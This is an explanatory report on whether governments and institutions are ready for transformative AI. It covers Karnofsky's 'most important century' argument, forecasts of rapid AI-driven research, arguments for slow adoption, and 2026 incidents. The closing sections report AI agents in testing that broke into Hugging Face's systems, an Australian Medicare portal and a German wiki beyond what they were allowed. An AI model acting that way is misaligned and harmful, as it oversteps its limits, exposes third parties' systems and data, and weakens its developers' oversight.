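# Is society ready for AI-driven change, and what makes people take it seriously?

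## What is the claim that civilisation is not ready?

To say that civilisation is not ready for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to claim that governments, companies and the public lack the knowledge, plans and attention they would need if AI changed the world as much as farming or factories did. The claim owes much of its present form to Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 2021 he published a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. In the last one, *Call to Vigilance*, he wrote that there was a lot he did not know, but that if this was the most important century, he felt confident that "we as a civilization aren't yet up to the challenges it presents".

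Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky defined it more loosely, as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions then in use and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, including those that mention the two revolutions. Preparedness means being able to detect a problem, decide on a response, carry it out and recover, all in the time available.

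### From automated science to a lasting outcome

Karnofsky's argument starts from a kind of AI he calls PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"). PASTA could be a single system or many working together, as long as it can do essentially all the human work in research and invention.

The next step in the argument is about economic growth. According to Karnofsky in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, for most of economic history more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population stopped keeping pace with wealth. AI that does research could restore it, because resources would buy more AIs, which would produce more ideas and so more resources. In standard growth models, fully automating innovation sends productivity to infinity within this century.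 This infinity is not meant literally. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky says a similar extrapolation could be read as the fastest growth possible before the economy hits its limits.

Growth like that would bring further technologies quickly. Karnofsky's main example is "digital people", conscious minds that exist as software and could copy themselves and run at different speeds. Another possibility is misaligned AI, which would pursue objectives incompatible with human ones. Whichever came to dominate might build civilisations with fixed values that spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years, so choices made around the time of the transition would shape everything after it. This is the boldest and least developed part of the argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical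 report supports it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues more fully that important features of society could become stable for millions or even trillions of years, and that they could take many different forms depending on what happens early.

Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He drew on several lines of evidence, three of which yield probabilities.

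| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| "Biological anchors" | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| "Semi-informative priors" | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

The biological anchors method estimates what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford it. The semi-informative priors method ignores the details of the technology and uses only how long people have tried to build such AI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they had not succeeded. The two methods' estimates differ widely by 2060, and Karnofsky's own figures are close to those from the anchors and the survey. The survey is less reliable than its row suggests, since a minority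 of respondents saw differently phrased questions and gave much later dates.

Karnofsky pointed out that many of the reports behind these numbers came from Open Philanthropy, where he was then co-chief executive. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside review that looked for faults in the forecast, concluded that the probabilities seemed reasonable given the reports. It also found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of Open Philanthropy's reports. The review is a good check on whether Karnofsky summarised his evidence fairly, but a much weaker check on whether that evidence leads to an accurate forecast.

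### What "not ready" meant

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky writes that the world feels to him like a plane speeding down a runway. It is going much faster than normal and still accelerating, and there is not much runway left. Meanwhile the passengers discuss how to arrange their seatbelts comfortably, say that the best moments in life are sitting with family and watching the white lines go by, or argue about whose fault the background roar is. The speed stands for economic growth of a few percent a year, which everyone alive is used to but which is extraordinary against the long run of history. Karnofsky thinks the plane might speed up further, or stop, or something else strange might happen. He does not predict a crash, but he complains that hardly anyone on board is asking which of these will happen.

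The passengers in the analogy are inattentive, and there is no crew. Most of what Karnofsky says about unreadiness is also about inattention. He thought that people should be somewhat over-attentive to the possibility of radical change, as a driver is to safety, and that in 2021 they gave it very little attention.

Karnofsky also thought that nobody was qualified to tell them whether to worry. Forecasting transformative AI draws on machine learning, neuroscience, growth economics, history and philosophy, and no job or credential makes a person an expert in all of them. He wrote that relying on AI researchers alone would be like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. There was no "field" of AI forecasting, and so no expert consensus like the one that supports action on climate change.

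A sceptic could take this as a reason to wait until hundreds or thousands of specialists have criticised one another's work and agreed. Karnofsky had some sympathy with that, but answered that there may not be time. He feared a slow-motion, higher-stakes version of the COVID-19 pandemic, where the best available analysis pointed to something big but the situation did not fit the patterns that institutions regularly handle. He also argued that wider attention is the most likely way to draw out a good rebuttal, if one exists, and that somebody who always waits for consensus will never be among the first to act on anything important. This last point is true, but it applies equally to every alarming idea that experts have not yet examined, so it is a reason to single out AI only when combined with the probabilities. Karnofsky does ask his readers to look hard for flaws first.

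It was also unclear what to do. Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?*, on Cold Takes, contrasts two outlooks. People with a "caution" outlook fear that developers will build something like PASTA too hastily, and want coordination and delay. People with a "competition" outlook care most about which country or company gets there first, and often want to go faster. A step that seems vital to one camp can look harmful to the other. Which camp is closer to the truth depends heavily on how hard it is to make advanced AI do what its makers intend. In an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some put the chance that failure to do this would drastically worsen the future below 5%, some above 95%, and others almost everywhere in between. Karnofsky doubted that even a trillion dollars would settle the matter, and he closed the series by asking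 for vigilance rather than action.

By July 2025, the shortage of things to do had eased. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), a long interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky lists 39 useful projects, most of them concrete enough that a person could tell whether they had worked. His verdict on the world hadn't changed, though. Asked to rate how well humanity was handling the arrival of AI on a scale from 0 to 10, he answered "pretty close to a 0". He still gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if people stayed reckless. In his view, being unready means running far too much risk, but disaster may still not follow. He was speaking as an employee of the AI company Anthropic, which his wife co-founded and in which he has a large financial stake.

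### Who gets to decide

Max Roser, the founder of the online publication Our World in Data, has a different worry. In *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (2022), he argues that a small number of people at a few technology firms understand how powerful AI is becoming, and that if everyone else stays uninformed, those few will decide how it changes everyone's lives. He proposes public funding, attention and engagement as the remedy.

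Roser backs this with a comparison of spending in 2020. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million that year on the alignment problem, which is how to keep powerful AI under human control. Corporate investment in AI came to $153 billion. Roser calls this more than 2,000 times as much, but his own figures put it between about 3,000 and 15,000 times. A large gap was to be expected, since the comparison sets one narrow branch of research against an entire industry's investment. It is decent evidence that alignment was neglected in 2020, but it doesn't show how well a finance ministry or a hospital would have coped with a sudden change.

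Roser and Karnofsky want people to pay attention to AI for different reasons, which can conflict. Roser sees public engagement as partly a question of who has the right to decide. Karnofsky mostly wants more people who share his concerns to be in useful positions, especially in AI companies and governments, by the time it becomes clear what to do. He also expects many people who start to care about AI to adopt the competition outlook, because beating a rival is easier to get excited about than avoiding a shared disaster. If he is right, a public that cares more about AI could push its government to race, a possibility Roser does not address.

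Neither writer invented the underlying complaint. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the time that laws, customs and institutions take to adjust to technological change. One of his examples was the long delay between the spread of dangerous factory machinery and laws to compensate injured workers. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and Ord built *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, around the same imbalance. In Ogburn's cases, institutions do eventually catch up, though people are harmed in the meantime. Sagan and Ord were thinking of dangers where a single failure might leave no survivors to adjust.

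### Two claims that often merge

"We are not ready" can mean that institutions are unprepared or that people do not take AI seriously. Karnofsky does not distinguish between the two, and nearly all his evidence is about whether people take AI seriously. He offers little evidence about institutions beyond the remark about the pandemic and the observation that no large organisation is dedicated to forecasting transformative AI.

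Either claim can be true without the other. Airline passengers seldom think about air-traffic control, but they are safe if the controllers do their work. Conversely, Roser recounts how the Dutch authorities, using an AI system, wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, which drove many poor families into hardship and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Being prepared would have meant having a way to detect and correct the errors before the damage spread, which didn't require anyone to have an opinion about transformative AI.

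*Call to Vigilance* asks in its last sentence for more people to see the situation for what it is, take it seriously and act when they can. People who take AI seriously may still not act on it, because attention and money are limited. It therefore helps to divide taking AI seriously into four steps: noticing the change, believing that it could be large, ranking it above other concerns, and acting on it.

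People can get stuck at any of these steps. Noticing may be harder than it sounds, since in Cold Takes' *Are we trending toward transformative AI?* Karnofsky doubts that transformative AI will feel "on the way" long before it arrives. A person may use AI every day and think of it as a handy tool, which is noticing without believing. Another may accept that AI could upend the economy but still vote based on housing prices. A minister may rank AI as the top priority and not know what to do about it. So evidence about one step is poor evidence about the next. For example, a poll in which most people say they are worried about AI doesn't show whether they would give up anything because of it.

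### How much survives the criticism

Critics, including some from the circles where Karnofsky's series was most popular, have complained that it is vague and lacks rigour. They say he never gives a criterion for a century's importance, so nobody can check whether this one qualifies. He first claims that this "could" be the most important century and gives probabilities only later, scattered across the essays. If civilisation may last for billions of years, any given century has a tiny prior chance of being the most important. Karnofsky concedes this, putting the chance below one in ten million, and answers that the present century is plainly not an average one. But he does not show how, for instance, fast growth makes transformative AI more likely. The critics also dislike his style. They say that calling his thesis "wild" and "wacky" in advance disarms readers who were about to object, and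 that vivid details make the story feel more plausible even though each added detail makes it less probable.

Much of this is fair, and the vagueness also discourages rebuttals. Karnofsky hoped that publicity would bring them out. Critics answer that a loosely stated argument is tedious to rebut because one must first make it precise, so experts may have stayed silent only because they preferred to spend their time on other things.

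In Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, he says he chose the title largely "as a wake-up call" and would still think the general idea importantly right if the title proved wrong. His own odds partly support this defence. If something like PASTA arrives this century, he gives at least a 50% chance that this is the most important century for humanity, and at least a 25% chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. Multiplying these by his two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 gives overall chances of at least one in three and one in six. Critics object that this defence lets him attract attention with the bold claim and retreat to the modest one when challenged.

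Taken by itself, the modest claim is that there is a substantial chance of transformative AI and that being unready for it would be bad. Objections about how this century ranks against others don't affect that claim, just as a city can build flood defences without settling whether the next flood will be the worst in its history. The claim also doesn't depend much on Karnofsky's preferred numbers. The lowest row of his table, which he did not adopt, still puts the chance at 8% by 2036, which is easily enough to justify some planning for an event on the scale of the industrial revolution.

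Other objections apply even to the modest claim. The vagueness of "transformative" matters more to people who have to prepare than to people debating the title, because they need a rough idea of what to watch for. There are sharper definitions. Roser cites one from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, who counts software as transformative if it raises the growth of the world economy to 20–30% a year, which a finance ministry could at least model. The modest claim also gives up the argument about billions of years. Without it, AI is one grave risk beside pandemics and nuclear war, and has to compete with them for money and attention. The case for noticing and believing is still good, but the case for ranking AI first is less conclusive.

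The modest claim also depends on speed. In his guide Cold Takes on AI, Karnofsky says the series' most central point is that the long-run future could come much faster than people tend to imagine. If transformative AI took three generations to spread through the economy, a society unready in 2021 would have decades to prepare, and its initial unreadiness would hardly matter.

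## Would AI-driven change come too fast for institutions to adapt?

Governments, courts and companies mostly adapt to a technology after it arrives, by watching what goes wrong and changing the rules, which works only if they have enough time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could do decades' worth of research in a few years, which would leave institutions very little time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like other technologies, will take decades to change how people live and work, however quickly it is invented.

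### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. On that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

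If human thought also sped up tenfold, the same events would just happen faster. The danger comes from whatever doesn't speed up. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology arrives at its actual historical pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have rigid timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

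None of this shows that a tenfold speed-up is coming. To argue that one is, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare how fast human and artificial research effort grow. The number of human researchers rises by about 4% a year. Developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train their biggest models, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power about three times as effective. Together, these raise "effective" training computation more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this lets developers run about ten times as many equally capable copies of a model on the same chips each year. The stock of chips for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year.

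This growth hardly matters while AI does a tiny share of the world's research. But if AI ever did as much research as all human scientists combined, at that rate it would do 25 times as much a year later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades.

More research effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, and they allow for this with a standard model from growth economics:

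growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and β at 2.4 because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology in this model settles into growing by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). To make it grow ten times as fast for a decade, research effort must first jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. A century of progress in ten years therefore takes roughly 600 times as much research effort.

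Their conservative scenario far exceeds that. They assume that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement, and still find that AI research effort grows ten-million-fold over the decade. In the model, this produces more than 300 years' worth of progress.

The model's weak point is that it treats thinking as the only input to research. Real research needs equipment, and some experiments can only happen one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that mathematics and computer science need few experiments, that AI could learn more from existing data, and that with so much thought available, researchers could design each experiment extremely well. But in a footnote they try a different model, where extra researchers soon run out of things to do in parallel. The same ten-million-fold rise then makes technology grow by 19.6% a year, compared with the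 roughly 15% needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. That figure doesn't account for easy discoveries running out, and they admit that "the case no longer seems clear". A large speed-up looks plausible if AI comes to match human researchers, but the factor of ten depends heavily on the choice of model, though even a threefold speed-up would be hard for a legislature to handle.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advanced enough to cause these problems could also solve some of them, but not all. Some dangers, such as new weapons, could come before AI advisers that people can trust. Some opportunities also close early. Rival countries may agree to share power while nobody knows who will be ahead, but the winner has much less reason to agree afterwards. Some remedies, such as reforming a slow institution, take a long time even with excellent advice, and people would still have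 to understand that advice and make the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want preparations to start now, from spreading data centres across democratic countries to getting governments ready to use AI. The point about slow remedies is the most robust of these, because it applies to any fast change, whether or not it amounts to a century of progress in a decade.

### What happens while a law is on its way

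METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It was about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

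Estimates of the doubling time vary. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited METR's early figure of roughly seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated 4.2 months at an 80% success rate.

If the true doubling time is four months and a law takes two years from first draft to entry into force, the length of job AI can do would double six times in that period, a 64-fold increase. If legislators began work when AI could do a two-hour job, the law would take effect when AI could do a 128-hour job, or more than three weeks of full-time work. The increase would be about 11-fold with a doubling time of seven months, and almost 300-fold with a doubling time of 89 days.

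Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues raise similar worries about monitoring in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction. The researchers warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. If capability doubled every four months, it would rise eightfold between one annual assessment and the next.

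METR's tasks are narrow and mostly involve software, so results on them reveal little about how well AI could run a school or negotiate a treaty. METR also calls time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that limit. It could only report "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, so it is hard to know whether the trend has held since. Even if it has, a model that can do tasks 64 times as long won't necessarily have 64 times the effect on the economy.

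How legislators write the law also matters. A duty to report accidents or to test models before release applies equally well to weaker and stronger models. The 64-fold rise is a bigger problem for laws that list particular dangerous abilities or assume a person will always be checking the work.

### Why invention is only the first stage

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, but they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they are not claiming that AI is trivial. Their argument is about how long a new method takes to change society. They divide the process into stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption happens when people and firms choose to use the products. Adoption spreads through society by diffusion, which may require firms to reorganise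 and governments to change laws.

Product development is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took over two decades because developers could not put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to collect data. A product may also have to learn separately in each workplace, because much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads.

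Safety concerns also slow adoption. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. They found that most relied on decades-old methods and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models.

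Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners first used it to replace the steam engine and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Nearly 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity.

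The essay makes the bold claim that its argument holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit. If most benefits and risks come from using AI, a laboratory breakthrough still has to pass through product design, testing, purchasing and reorganisation. This gives institutions time to respond and many places to intervene. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, new curbs such as circuit breakers paused trading during sudden falls.

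MacAskill and Moorhouse use the FDA's timetable to show how institutions fall behind, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite FDA supervision of medical devices as one of the things that keep AI from spreading too fast. Both are right about the FDA. An institution that has to approve a technology before people can use it slows the technology down to its own speed, but one that only responds to events does not. Institutional slowness therefore protects people only when a harmful technology needs approval before use.

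The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects most of this argument. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. The dispute over caution comes partly from looking at different uses of AI. Nobody needs a regulator's permission to use a chatbot at work, and a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI by August 2024. But most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

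AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay between machines being able to do all work and machines actually doing it. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. This gap is weak evidence, though, because small changes in wording can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, and Karnofsky's doubts about relying on AI researchers alone apply here too.

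### Has adoption kept pace in 2026?

In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms reporting that they use AI rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months. An ability that doubles every four months would rise fourfold in that time.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the economy changes as soon as models improve. But it doesn't show that change will take decades. If the share kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of firms would be using AI in under five years, and new technologies often spread faster after the early stages of adoption. A yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a firm where one employee drafts emails with AI from one that has reorganized around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about reorganization.

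Narayanan updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He now describes four stages. The last and slowest is adaptation, when organisations restructure around a technology. He thinks this takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering, where people have taken up AI unusually fast.

His explanation is that writing code was never most of the job. Engineers also have to work out what customers need, test and maintain the software, and take responsibility for it. He puts coding and debugging at perhaps a third of the work. If so, an AI that coded and debugged instantly would let an engineer finish only one and a half times as much as before, because the other two thirds of the work would remain.

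Another obstacle is reliability. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that succeeds 70% of the time may succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan says the usual tests do not distinguish between these two cases. His team found that, across models released by three leading companies over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. METR's usual time horizon has a related limitation, because it describes tasks at which the model fails half the time.

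The 2026 evidence so far fits Narayanan's account of jobs and firms fairly well. It is a weaker test of his forecast, because a 30-year transformation and an eight-year one could look much the same after two years. Disappointing models don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument either, since it is supposed to hold for strong ones. When interest in their work surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some people in 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this was strange, and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product update changed their views. In the keynote, Narayanan said he defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

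### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that AI able to design its own successor without human help does not exist yet and may never, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company reports that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this speeds up its work. It says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

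The share of code that a model writes doesn't measure how much faster research goes, because code is only part of research. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, and it sells the product it was rating. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

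Outside tests have been less favourable. Narayanan's group gave agents machine-learning questions that researchers had already studied but not yet published on, and asked those researchers to judge the results. In the first two cases, the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. In *At a glance*, a list of their own essays, Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as early evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases is a small sample, but the judges knew the questions very well and had no product to sell.

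The most useful analysis comes from a group of economists. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no additional researchers or computing power. They consider two effects. Existing algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find further improvements. The acceleration sustains itself if

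(effect of existing algorithms on discovery) + (effect of algorithms on AI ability) × (effect of AI ability on discovery) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first effect is 0.2, the second 1 and the third 0.5, and that they combine to give a total of 0.7. Algorithms that are 1% better would then produce only 0.7% more improvement per month, so progress would continue, but its percentage rate would gradually fall. If the total were above 1, that rate would rise with each round of improvement.

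Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. They calculate that for acceleration to become self-sustaining, a one-point rise in the score would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. They add that this figure has recently been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

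The 9% is based on developers' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, so it could easily be wrong. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they found no overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck that might stop an acceleration, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

Several things could stop AI from rapidly accelerating its own development. Researchers need computing power to test ideas. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If two steps each use half of the computing needed to train a model, eliminating the computing for one only halves the total. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggests that agents will do best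 where trying an idea takes few resources, as in finding better ways to prompt a model, and worse at the initial, large-scale training, where finding out whether a change works takes a lot of time and computing.

AI progress could also speed up in only some areas. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that improve algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy, and show that the first could improve rapidly without the second. Narayanan similarly expects self-improvement to help most with things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. He doubts that it would bring human creativity or shorten the 10 to 15 years that clinical trials can take. The economists and Narayanan therefore agree that a breakthrough inside an AI company need not change most jobs soon afterwards.

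But a result below the threshold offers limited reassurance, because it only means that progress would not keep accelerating if researchers and computing power stopped growing. Both are still growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and that staff numbers at the leading companies have been doubling or tripling each year. The 64-fold rise in the time it takes to pass a law would happen if the measured trend continued, even without self-sustaining acceleration.

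### Harms that do not wait for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply to harms that happen when many organisations use AI. Other harms need only one user.

| Harm | Who must use AI first | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses | A large share of employers | Reorganising work, unreliable agents, regulation |
| Bad decisions about patients or benefits | The hospital or agency itself | Safety testing, approval, purchasing |
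| Cyber attacks | The attacker | Defences, limited access to the strongest models |
| Biological attacks | The attacker | Getting materials, equipment and practical skill |
| One country or company gaining a decisive lead | A few developers or a government | Chips, experiments, rivals |

Kapoor and Narayanan accept this distinction. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about cyber and biological risks. They say their claim about jobs depends on AI spreading slowly, while their claim about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

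Biological attacks leave the authorities more time to respond than cyberattacks do. A biological attacker needs materials, laboratory equipment and skills that are hard to learn from text, and each of these gives the authorities a chance to intervene. A cyber attacker can do almost everything on a computer. A narrow acceleration would also first improve abilities whose results are easy to check, including coding, so it could harm computer security even if it left most jobs safe.

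Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about cyber attacks in the long run. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had a large advantage for a period in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time. They also think that restricting access to the strongest models helps for a few months at most, because freely downloadable models soon catch up.

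Some harms may occur before a product goes on sale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. Their essay also leaves out military AI because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. A government or company that used AI to pull far ahead of its rivals would not need the rest of the economy to adopt it first.

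Slow adoption can make cyber risks worse, because defending a computer system means buying new security tools, learning to use them, and installing fixes without breaking anything. A hospital that takes a year to change its software won't replace its staff quickly, but it may spend that year with a flaw that attackers already know how to find. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for stronger defences in such places. They say this takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at these.

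## How prepared are governments and companies now?

The events of 2026 tested some of the four parts of preparedness (detecting, deciding, acting and recovering) more than others. Governments did worst at detecting, because they learned of several AI incidents only from the companies responsible or from journalists. The European Union and a few American states now have powers to act but have hardly used them. Recovery is the hardest part to judge because the harm so far has been small.

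### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read unpublished government statistics. OpenAI had not released the model behind the agent, and says the agent reached no personal health records. Most of the dates below come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

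| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI discovers the intrusion | 44–74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian government | 84 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the findings of a review | 145 |

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing its records after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, so at least 44 of the 84 days passed before the company knew. It then waited another 10 to 40 days before giving notice. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. No law required it to act faster. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that the decision to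 notify was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

A legal deadline would have shortened only the time between discovering the incident and reporting it. California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident once they know of it. Under the same rule, Australia would have heard at most 25 days sooner. Most of the delay happened because nobody noticed what the agent was doing at the time.

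Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice either. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not written to the agency, and OpenAI sent that message to a generic inbox. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, nevertheless said the review showed that the bodies overseeing the country's cybersecurity were among the best in the world. The government has not published the full review, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

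Older audits of Services Australia were less favourable. The Australian National Audit Office found the agency only "partly effective" at managing the privacy of its clients' information. An internal audit in September 2023 found that staff were not finishing their assessments of data breaches within the 30 days the law allows, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Both findings concern personal data, which the OpenAI agent did not reach, but they are a reason to doubt that a deadline makes an organisation act quickly if it lacks the staff or systems to meet it.

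OpenAI did improve quickly once it tried. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during training and testing, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when an agent got into a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the state within 48 hours, down from 84 days. That is a large improvement, though it is one case and rests on the company's own account.

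### How governments find out

Besides the Medicare case, OpenAI was late to disclose an incident in spring 2026, when its agents hijacked a German wiki site. It confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI's denial covered only its lawyers. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) records that on 5 September the company promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents. By then it had known about the Medicare intrusion since August, but it did not tell Australia until five days later.

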